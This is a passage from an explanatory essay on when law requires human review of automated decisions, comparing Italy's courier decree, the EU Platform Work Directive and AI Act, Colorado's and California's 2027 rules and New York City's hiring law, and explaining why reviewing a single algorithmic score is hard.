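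The decree goes further than the Directive on account closures in one respect. Lavori Pubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026) reports that a decision to restrict, suspend or end the relationship is void unless a human alone took it. The Directive requires a platform to correct a closure that infringes the courier's rights, or to pay compensation, but it does not make the closure void. In Italy, a closure that a human alone did not decide has no legal effect, so the courier doesn't need to prove that it was also unjustified.

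Open's *Rider, stop ai licenziamenti decisi dagli algoritmi* (2026) quotes the decree's phrase "esclusivamente da un essere umano" (exclusively by a human being). Taken strictly, "exclusively" could rule out even a software recommendation. That reading is unlikely, because the decree also regulates decisions that software supports, but a dismissed courier's lawyer will argue for it.

The decree may also fall short by letting software suspend an account for up to 72 hours to prevent fraud or unauthorised access or to protect safety, because Article 10(5) of the Directive has no such exception. There is a practical case for the exception, since an immediate lock also protects a courier whose login is stolen at midnight. But the courier in the earlier example would lose about €180 in three working days, and national law may improve on the Directive's protections but not reduce them. A court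 could ask whether a short security lock is a "suspension" at all, which is roughly how the Amsterdam district court treated Uber's temporary locks in 2021.

The platform has 15 days to explain a decision and 14 days to answer a request for review, so a courier who waits for the explanation before requesting a review could get the final answer 29 days after first complaining. This delay is less of a problem for account closures and unpaid work, because the platform must provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

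Fines range from €3,000 to €10,000, or up to €60,000 when a breach affects at least 50 workers and concerns matters such as pay or dismissal, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026). These are small compared with the €5 million that Foodinho had to pay in 2024. But the Directive also applies the GDPR's maximum fines to breaches of Articles 7 to 11, which data protection authorities enforce, so fines for those breaches could exceed €60,000.

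A separate Italian decree of the same year, number 179, is much narrower. It implements Italy's law on AI and forbids employers to start, change or end an employment relationship by automated processing alone when they use certain high-risk AI systems. Dagnino explains in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro* that when employers search for and select candidates, the ban covers only the final decision. The legislators added this limit after parliament had examined the draft.

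Under that decree, the hiring company could let software remove the 900 applicants as long as a person made the final choice. Those applicants would still have Article 22 of the GDPR, which national law cannot take away, and Dagnino thinks the decree adds fairly little to it. But in one year the same country adopted a rule for couriers that covers any step software supports and a rule for job applicants that covers only the last step. Couriers therefore get more protection against a bad rating than applicants get against a cut-off that removes them entirely.

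### After the deadline

Most governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the Directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three states that had transposed it: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would be late.

Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that a count by the news site EUobserver just after the deadline added Lithuania, bringing the total to four. In about ten other states, the government had closed a consultation or published a draft, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give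 platform workers employee status, but employee status is a separate issue from explaining an algorithm's decisions.

Some of the late states are not close to finishing. Poland published its draft in August, and Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) describes it as going well beyond the minimum on employment status. The draft then drew more than 700 comments, and the minister now expects the law to take effect next year, according to Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*. Latvia's welfare ministry sent its bill to other ministries only in mid-October and gave no date for finishing, according to Jauns.lv's *Два года оказалось мало* (2026).

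The Commission can now start proceedings against the states that missed the deadline, first with a formal letter and eventually at the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay with an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. It also suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the text, because employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

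Late transposition directly disadvantages couriers, because a person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a two-week deadline or a contact person that no statute mentions. A courier in Turin who received only eight orders on a Friday evening can now demand a written explanation, while a courier using the same app in Berlin can still use the GDPR but must first show that software alone made the decision.

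## How strongly must a machine influence a decision before review is owed?

The Platform Work Directive covers any decision that software supports, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software takes alone. Many decisions fall between the two, such as the shortlist that the recruiter in the hiring example makes with the scores on the screen. Colorado and California will apply new rules to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, and the two states' rules treat this recruiter very differently.

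### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's governor signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026) on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broader 2024 AI law that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The new Act applies if a company uses software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output from personal data, and that output "materially influences" a decision about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

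A machine's output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome. It can do so by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise changing how somebody makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

This settles some of the questions that Article 22 leaves open. A ranking can bring a process under the Act even when a manager makes the decision, so nobody has to work out whether the ranking is itself a decision. An early step can also be a consequential decision, because the Act covers any "decision, determination, or action" about selecting a person for a job. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, gives the example of an employer whose software picks 10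 of 87 applicants for interview. The draft treats the other 77 as having suffered an adverse outcome, and the hiring company's 900 low scorers are in the same position.

The Act provides no method for determining whether a score affected the outcome when a person also looked at the case, but it allows the state attorney general to write rules with presumptions and examples.

### What the Act leaves out

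The Act excludes calculators, spell-checkers and databases. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. The hiring company might therefore avoid the Act by replacing its software with a spreadsheet that gives ten points for each year of experience, as long as a person analyses the result. Hildebrandt worried about this kind of gap in laws that cover only data-driven software.

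Another exclusion covers tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This is reasonable for a translation, but a summary can considerably affect an application. If a program shortens a six-page CV to five lines and leaves out the applicant's most relevant job, the recruiter may reject the person even though the program gave no score. The exclusion probably does not cover a summary that describes the applicant as "a weak communicator", because under the August proposals an inference includes any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the software reaches.

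The Colorado Act also leaves out fraud prevention, and it covers work only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship. Both limits would have made it hard for Uber's drivers in the Amsterdam case to rely on the Act, since Uber closed their accounts for suspected fraud and treats its drivers as self-employed. Most of the couriers whom the Platform Work Directive protects would also fall outside the Act.

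The Act may also not cover welfare offices. Public benefits are on its list of subjects, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law, headed by the attorney general, interprets the Act as not applying to state and local governments. If so, the Act would not cover a Colorado agency that ran a system like SyRI or the Austrian jobseeker tool.

### What a rejected person can ask for

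A company must tell people that it uses covered software before the software influences a decision about them. If the result is bad for the person, the company must describe the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data, and can request "meaningful human review" of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct the dates of a job but cannot demand that the company change a score of 41. The applicant can still ask for a review of the rejection that followed from the score.

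The Act sets a demanding standard for meaningful review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant primary evidence available, such as the application itself. The reviewer must not "default to the system output" and needs enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it.

One example in the August draft was less demanding. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. If the hiring company followed this example, an applicant who scored 41 could ask for a review and learn only that the software had produced that score and that the cut-off was 60. That would be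 hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence. The draft gives a better example about a tenant whose record lists rule violations but omits that the landlord had cleared them. In that case, the reviewer must consider the new evidence, because rerunning the software would produce the same mistake.

The right to human review is limited mainly by whether a review is "commercially reasonable." Under the adopted rules, the factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and whether qualified reviewers are available. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review (2026).

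The law firm Ogletree asked whether it would be reasonable for an employer with hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants to reconsider every decision. The August draft required a written justification and a response specific to each person's evidence, so a review might take 20 minutes. If 20 of the hiring company's 900 rejected applicants asked for one, the reviews would take less than seven hours, which no employer of that size could plausibly call unreasonable. If all 900 asked, they would take 300 hours. Whether review is reasonable therefore seems to depend on how many people ask, although each applicant's interest in a review is the same.

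The October draft presumed that a review is reasonable if the person faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as food, shelter or required medical care. A lost job opportunity would rarely meet that description.

A jobseeker who asks for a review immediately could also wait 75 days for the result, because a company may take 30 days to send its explanation and 45 days to complete the review. The August draft required the company to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but few employers would keep a job open for that long.

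### Two standards in August

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor and asked the public which to adopt. Under the strict definition, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and the fact that other factors mattered more is not enough to make it so. Under the lenient definition, a factor is de minimis if it is not "a substantial factor", which may be true if independent factors played a significantly larger role. A score that contributed about a fifth of the reasons for a rejection would not be de minimis under the strict definition but might be under the lenient one.

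Both versions contained the same rebuttable presumption, a rule under which the company is taken to have used the output unless it produces evidence to the contrary. The presumption applied to an output such as a rank or score if three things were true:

- it concerned the person in question;
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or it screened the information that reached the decision-maker;
- it was consistent with the outcome.

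The strict and lenient versions differed in what evidence could rebut the presumption. Under the strict version, the evidence was judgement independent of the output, such as a verdict the recruiter wrote down before seeing the score. Under the lenient version, it was the quality of the recruiter's own work, including whether the recruiter analysed substantial other information, had the authority and expertise to decide, and reached an outcome that fitted that information.

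| What the recruiter does | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the application, records a verdict, then opens the score, which agrees | Presumption rebutted | Presumption probably rebutted |
| Reads the application with the score in view and agrees with it | Hard to rebut | Rebutted if the recruiter has authority and expertise |
| Looks only at the score and follows it | Not rebutted | Not rebutted |
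| Reads the application and goes against the score | No presumption | No presumption |

The two versions differ mainly in the second row, which probably describes how most recruiters who use such software work. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, companies with today's workflows could more easily claim under the lenient version that the Act does not apply to them.

The strict version is better at detecting influence. A recruiter can read an application carefully and still judge it more harshly because of the score of 41 beside it, and a record of careful reading would not show this. The strict version would also have been fairly easy to meet for the 100 applications, since the company could have hidden each score until the recruiter entered a verdict. But it would have brought a great many ordinary decisions under the Act, including those of a manager who glanced at a score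 after reading a file thoroughly.

One item of evidence in the strict version was badly worded, because it let a company point out that the decision-maker "did not view" the output. Nobody views the scores of the 900 applicants below the cut-off, since the software acts on them directly. The company would still have lost the argument, because the output was clearly part of the decision, but a rule meant to clarify the Act should have been worded to prevent it.

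### What changed in October

After more than sixty comments, the Department published a new draft on 6 October. It kept the presumption and chose a standard closer to California's, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). Evidence that could rebut the presumption included independent analysis of substantial primary evidence by someone with the expertise and authority to decide differently. It also still mattered whether the decision-maker had consulted the output at all.

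Mondaq describes two new considerations, which are whether the company's internal documents instruct staff to treat the output as authoritative and whether the software uses data that a person could not reasonably review. If a tool scores applicants on thousands of features of their voices, a recruiter has no way to check the score and no independent reason to agree with it.

The draft also added employment examples, summarised in the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). A promotion tool that scores candidates is presumed to influence the decision even if the manager interviews everyone and reviews their files. The same holds for a tool that ranks applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without giving numbers. If a staffing firm's software produces the shortlist, the employer who hires from it is still responsible.

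The condition that the output be consistent with the outcome is awkward to apply to a ranked list. Suppose the recruiter shortlists 10 of the 100 applicants, and seven of them are in the software's top ten. The recruiter has rejected three people from the top ten and 87 from outside it. The presumption would help the 87, but the other three would have to show influence in some other way. That seems fair, because the recruiter rejected those three despite their high rankings.

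But consistency alone is weak evidence of influence. Suppose the recruiter never saw the scores and judged applications in a way unrelated to the software's. If the software favoured ten applicants and the recruiter chose ten, about 81 of the recruiter's 90 rejections would still match the software's by chance, because both rejected most applicants. Cases where the person and the machine agree were a main point of dispute at the public hearing on 26 October, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

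### The rules adopted in November

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions of the final text, which the Department adopted on 19 November 2026. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The "deployer" is the company that uses the software, here the employer.

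In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the person at the top of the ranked list, the presumption stands.

The employer can show that the decision-maker made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the Act's abbreviation for the software it covers). The employer can also show that this person had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

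The reference to time is useful because an employer can check review time in its own records. Reviewing 100 applications at five minutes each takes 8 hours 20 minutes. If the recruiter's calendar shows two hours for the task, each application got an average of 72 seconds. The European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 only imply a time requirement.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists two other ways an output can count. The employer may use it to filter or narrow the information people consider, or to make the decision without meaningful human involvement. Either would cover the 900 applicants whose scores nobody saw.

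The adopted test puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records. German courts disagreed on this question when borrowers claimed that a bank had relied on a SCHUFA score. But a recruiter who sees the score while reading each application can still keep a rejection outside Colorado's Act by documenting a proper reading, even if the score swayed the result. Colorado has in effect chosen to regulate careless review and accept some hidden influence.

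### When can Colorado enforce it?

The rules were not yet final in early December. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general must give a formal opinion before the Department files the rules with the secretary of state, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays enforcement further. xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to ask a federal court to block the Act. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Moore & Van Allen notes that xAI might not make the request. The order does not change the Act's starting date, so companies must still comply from 1 January 2027.

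Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, because the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. If a violation can be corrected, the company usually has 60 days to correct it before the attorney general can sue. This grace period does not cover knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. The Department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

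For the financial year 2026–27, the legislature gave the Department only $46,190 for this work, assuming the Act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Unless that budget grows, most rejected applicants will depend on employers applying the presumption to themselves.

### California asks whether the software replaced a person

California's regulations, issued under its privacy law, cover software that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation* gives the automatic rejection of job applicants as an example. Companies must comply with the regulations from the same day as Colorado's.

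Under California's regulations, software substantially replaces people if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This is close to the European idea of meaningful human involvement, but California sets out the requirements in the rule itself.

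CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, told Colorado in July that the state's threshold was "significantly lower" than California's. That was true of the statute, but later rules have narrowed the difference. Both states now ask whether a competent person with authority examined other information. But in Colorado a score on the recruiter's screen is enough to raise the presumption, while California has no such presumption, so an employer with no record of what its recruiter did is worse off in Colorado.

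The rights differ as well. California generally lets people opt out of the software before it makes a decision about them. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. It also doesn't have to offer one in hiring if it uses the software only to assess how well somebody would do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

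The hiring company may be able to use that exception. Its cut-off clearly replaces human decision-making, so the regulations would apply to all 900 rejections. But under the exception, the rejected applicants could receive a notice and some information without getting an opt-out or a human review.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has had a similar trigger in force for longer. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law does not require a human to review rejections.

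The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached from other factors. The company's cut-off meets this definition, but the recruiter's use of the scores probably does not, unless the company has told the recruiter to weigh them most heavily.

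In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined how employers responded to the law. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 with published bias audits and 13 with notices to candidates. The study could not establish how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and one that decides it does not has nothing to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

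In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because candidates cannot easily complain about software they don't know about.

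Colorado's presumption partly addresses this problem, since an employer can no longer disregard a tool just because a person makes the final choice. But the employer is still the first to judge whether its evidence rebuts the presumption. If it decides that its recruiters review applications properly, it will send no notices or explanations, and applicants will not learn that they were scored. Neither law requires employers to record these decisions and the evidence for them in a public register, which would let outsiders distinguish employers whose recruiters review applications properly from those whose recruiters do not.

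### Preparatory steps under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system before anyone uses it, so its rules on influence determine which software counts as "high-risk" and must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

The Act lists high-risk uses, and software that analyses and filters job applications is among them. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The phrase is almost the same as Colorado's, although the EU adopted it two years earlier. A system can qualify in any of four ways:

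| Exemption | An example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Detecting duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the language of a letter somebody has written |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Checking afterwards whether a teacher departed from their usual grading |
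| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it only performs a preparatory task. Scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling, so the software is high-risk however much the recruiter does afterwards. The hiring company therefore can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks by claiming that its scores only prepare the recruiter's assessment.

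That rule is easier to apply than any test of influence, because it depends on what the software does, not on how people use its output. But it doesn't cover some influential tools. A program that finds CVs containing certain keywords may not evaluate anybody, so its provider could argue that it doesn't profile people and only does preparatory work for an assessment. In Barcelona, a search of that kind determined which jobseekers the analyst saw. The provider also makes the first judgement on whether its system is exempt and must document it, which allows some of the same self-assessment that weakened the New York law.

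High-risk status brings a duty to supervise the system but does not entitle a rejected applicant to human review. Article 86 instead gives individuals a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

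Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the 90 applicants whom the recruiter passed over could use it to request an explanation if the recruiter based the shortlist on the scores. The article does not specify how heavily the recruiter must have relied on the scores. An applicant might learn that a low score for continuity of employment counted heavily and still have no right under the Act to a review of the decision. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

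The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for hiring software until 2 December 2027. Article 86's own starting date is less clear, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed obligations. But it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring software as high-risk do not apply yet, so an applicant who tried to use it in December 2026 would probably fail.

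### Five triggers and two groups of applicants

The table applies five triggers to the 900 applicants below the cut-off and to the 90 whom the recruiter passed over after reading the applications in order of score. The Platform Work Directive would not protect either group, because they are not platform workers, but its wording shows how such a trigger would apply to them.

| Trigger | Source | The 900 below the cut-off | The 90 on the recruiter's ranked list | What follows if it applies |
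|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely | GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter properly considered each application | A ban unless an exception applies, then usually review on request |
| Draws strongly | The SCHUFA judgment | Covered, because the score itself is a decision | Covered if the scores largely determined the shortlist | The same as under Article 22, but for whoever produced the score |
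| Take or support | Platform Work Directive | Covered | Covered | Explanation, and review on request |
| Materially influence | Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered, unless the company proves an independent review | Explanation, and review if commercially reasonable |
| Substantially replace | California | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter understood the scores, weighed other information and could decide differently | An opt-out or an appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |

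All five triggers reach the cut-off. They disagree only about the ranked list, and there the result depends on what the recruiter did.

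## Why is a single automated decision hard to review?

Suppose applicant 437, whose 41 points fell below the hiring company's cut-off, asks for a review, and a recruiter examines the file carefully. The recruiter can reverse the rejection, has half an hour to spend and has no wish to defend the software. It is still unclear what the recruiter should check the score against.

### Nobody knows the right answer

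The score predicts how well somebody would do a job they don't have. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates two senses in which such a decision may be correct. It may match the truth, as when a bank refuses somebody who would not have repaid, or it may match the evidence, as when the bank refuses somebody whose chance of repaying is below its chosen threshold. Nobody knows the truth on the day of the decision, so a reviewer can usually check only whether the decision matches the evidence.

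OQ's SCHUFA score was an estimated 86% chance of paying. Suppose a lender requires 90% and the estimate is accurate. If 100 people with OQ's score apply, the lender refuses them all, although about 86 would have repaid. Every refusal follows the lender's rule, and a reviewer can't tell which applicants would have repaid.

Waiting doesn't show whether a refusal was a mistake, because a refused borrower has no loan to repay and a rejected applicant never starts the job. Organisations therefore find out only about their mistaken acceptances. A lender could lend to 200 randomly chosen people below the threshold and count how many repay. The result would help it judge whether 90 is a sensible threshold, but a reviewer would learn very little from it about OQ.

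Decisions about past facts are easier to check. An investigator with the payslips can find out whether somebody lied on an unemployment claim. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in these claims. It flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those flags were false, according to law professor Aziz Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*.

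Huq's longer article, *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen's actual colour. The owner, who is out, can only infer from the nine-tenths figure that the screen is probably blue. Software that flags an insurance claim because it resembles fraudulent ones relies on the owner's kind of evidence, but a reviewer can investigate whether the claim is in fact fraudulent. A reviewer of a loan or hiring decision can't yet check whether the applicant will repay the loan or do the job well, because that hasn't happened.

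Comparing models can partly make up for not knowing the right answer. Developers can usually train many models on the same data that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some people. Suppose the vendor trains 100 of them, and 65 reject applicant 437 while 35 do not. If the evidence warrants keeping the applicant, 65 models are wrong, and if it warrants rejection, 35 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this lower bound holds in general if the data about the person are correct, and they want organisations to disclose it.

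The figure shows the reviewer that the rejection depended heavily on which model the vendor happened to choose, but it doesn't settle whether to reverse the decision. The models will often disagree about people close to the cut-off, and a company that reversed all those rejections would in effect lower its cut-off and have a new set of borderline applicants just below it.

### A score without its steps

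The recruiter can see the 41 but not how the software calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 2016, when Eric Loomis challenged the use of a risk score in his sentencing. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. According to Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, the court acknowledged that the program's opacity was a significant problem but upheld its use, even though Loomis could not verify his score. Huq notes that the court also forbade judges to treat such a score as the determinative factor in whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. This limits the score's weight, but a judge who can't see the calculation still can't tell whether it contains a mistake.

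Stewart argues that people can understand a decision and still be unable to challenge it. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot check it, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. The people affected won 101 of the 109 concluded cases in which they had obtained at least some evidence of how the system behaved, and one of the 11 in which they had not.

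The gap is very large, but it probably exaggerates the effect of access to evidence. Stewart, who coded all the cases alone, thinks selection almost certainly explains part of the gap, since people with strong cases are more likely to get evidence and to persist. The coding rule also contributes. Where access was in doubt, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such plaintiffs are already more likely to win.

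An explanation gives the reviewer something to work with, but only limited help. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a European company might give applicant 437 a counterfactual explanation, such as that one more year of continuous employment would have raised the score from 41 to 60. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that many such statements are true of the same decision. Being ten years younger might also have been enough. Knowing about the extra year helps the applicant plan the next application, but knowing about the effect of age gives the applicant a ground for challenging this decision. A company that chooses which to disclose therefore has good reason to prefer the extra year.

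Testing all the suspicious changes is laborious because they have to be tested in combination as well as one at a time. Huang and Grote describe a model in which being white would not have changed the result and being a man would not have changed it, but being a white man would have. With two characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with six there are 63.

An odd explanation is also weaker evidence of a wrong decision than it seems. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and its explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have improved their chances. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a conflict with common sense establishes only that the model is wrong somewhere near this person's data. Most models are wrong somewhere, and the refusal may still be right.

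State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, gave legal experts several kinds of computer-generated explanation for a credit decision. In nine questionnaires and six interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The study is very small, but its participants work on law and AI, so a recruiter with little time to review a rejection would probably understand such explanations no better.

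### One place, two applicants

The hiring company is filling one job. If the recruiter concludes that applicant 437 should have got it, somebody else would have to lose it, and that person may already have a contract.

Reviewing the cut-off is easier, because adding one more application to the 100 on the recruiter's desk takes five minutes and displaces nobody. To add someone to the shortlist, the company must either hold an eleventh interview or drop the tenth candidate. Review is therefore easiest at the early steps, where current rules are least certain to require it, and most disruptive at the final decision.

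Suppose a school like the British one whose program discriminated against women has 100 places, and a reviewer finds that one rejected woman should have ranked 80th. Admitting her moves 21 people down by one, and the person ranked 100th loses their place despite having done nothing wrong and taken no part in the review. Article 22 would not help that person, because a human decided to displace them.

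A place in a ranking is also a comparison. Whether number 437 should have passed depends on whether they were better than somebody who did, and the answer is partly in other people's files, which the applicant generally has no right to see. If the medical school's program marked down all women, a reviewer who corrected one woman's rank would leave the others marked down, and the person who lost the last place might be one of them.

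An organisation can sometimes avoid this by creating an extra place or promising one in the next round. That works for one successful complaint, but probably not for fifty.

### Too many decisions, each too small

Small effects add up for shoppers, as they do for Uber's drivers. Zuiderveen Borgesius's study for the Council of Europe gives the example of automated pricing that consistently charges some groups more. If an online shop's software charges customers in certain postcodes 2% extra, a €50 basket costs them €51. Somebody who buys one every week pays €52 more over a year, and 100,000 such customers together pay €5.2 million more.

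Nobody asks for a review over one euro, and the reviewer's time would cost the shop more than the refund. A reviewer would see a basket at €51, an ordinary price. To find anything wrong, they would have to know what people elsewhere paid for the same goods that day.

The courier with the €4.80 order has the same difficulty, which is one reason why the Platform Work Directive also requires regular evaluations.

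### A pattern that no file contains

Each of those obstacles affects a reviewer who is looking for an error about one person. Discrimination may leave no sign in one person's file at all, as with the applicants who qualified abroad. Suppose that 500 of the hiring company's 1,000 applicants are men and 500 are women, and that the 100 who pass the cut-off are divided like this:

| | Applicants | Passed | Rejected | Pass rate |
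|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 60 | 440 | 12% |
| Women | 500 | 40 | 460 | 8% |

The women's pass rate is 0.67 times the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign in hiring.

The gap could be due to chance, so we compare it with the standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by luck alone. The overall pass rate is 10%, so the standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 × (1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.019. The actual difference is 0.04, about 2.1 standard errors. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3.5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

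Suppose one of the 460 rejected women asks for a review. If women had passed at the men's rate, 60 would have passed instead of 40, so about 20 of the 460 lost out. The chance that this woman is one of them is about 4%, so she would most likely have failed anyway. Even if she is one of the 20, the reviewer could not tell, because her file contains the same kind of score as everybody else's.

The gap doesn't prove that the software is at fault either, because more of the men may have held a qualification that the job requires. Checking that means comparing men and women with similar qualifications, which again takes many files.

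People rejected by an automated system are badly placed to discover whether it discriminates. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a customer whom a bank's website refuses a loan. The customer can't see whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women, and the bank may not have noticed either. European non-discrimination law prohibits neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification, but the victim must first show the disproportionate effect, which she can't do from her own case alone.

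A public authority can sometimes produce the evidence for a rejected applicant. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, for $365,000 in 2023. Stewart explains that the agency could examine the hiring software's results across many applicants and show that it systematically filtered out people over 55.

Small numbers also make discrimination hard to detect. With 100 men and 100 women and the same pass rates, the gap would be 0.9 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. A small employer could use discriminatory software for years without being able to tell from its own figures. The vendor could see the pattern much sooner if it has the results of all its clients.

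Statistics can also miss discrimination because, as Huang and Grote note, a model may perform similarly for different groups and still discriminate against an individual. If the software marks down one woman for a career break and one man for a foreign surname, the pass rates for men and women may be identical.

### What a reviewer can still put right

Individual review still works well when the reviewer has something definite to check, and wrong data is the best example. Huq recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person examined the result.

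The reviewer in a case like Taylor's doesn't need to know how the software works. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an organisation that trusts its own model has to accept the result it gives for the correct data. They conclude that people should be able to see the data about them and test what the model does with a corrected version.

A reviewer can also catch a misapplied rule. For example, the hiring company might require a forklift licence, and the software might drop an applicant whose valid licence has a foreign name. Or the software might apply a cut-off of 60 instead of 40 because somebody forgot to change it after the previous vacancy. Number 437 would have passed at 40. In both cases, the company's rules determine the right answer without any prediction.

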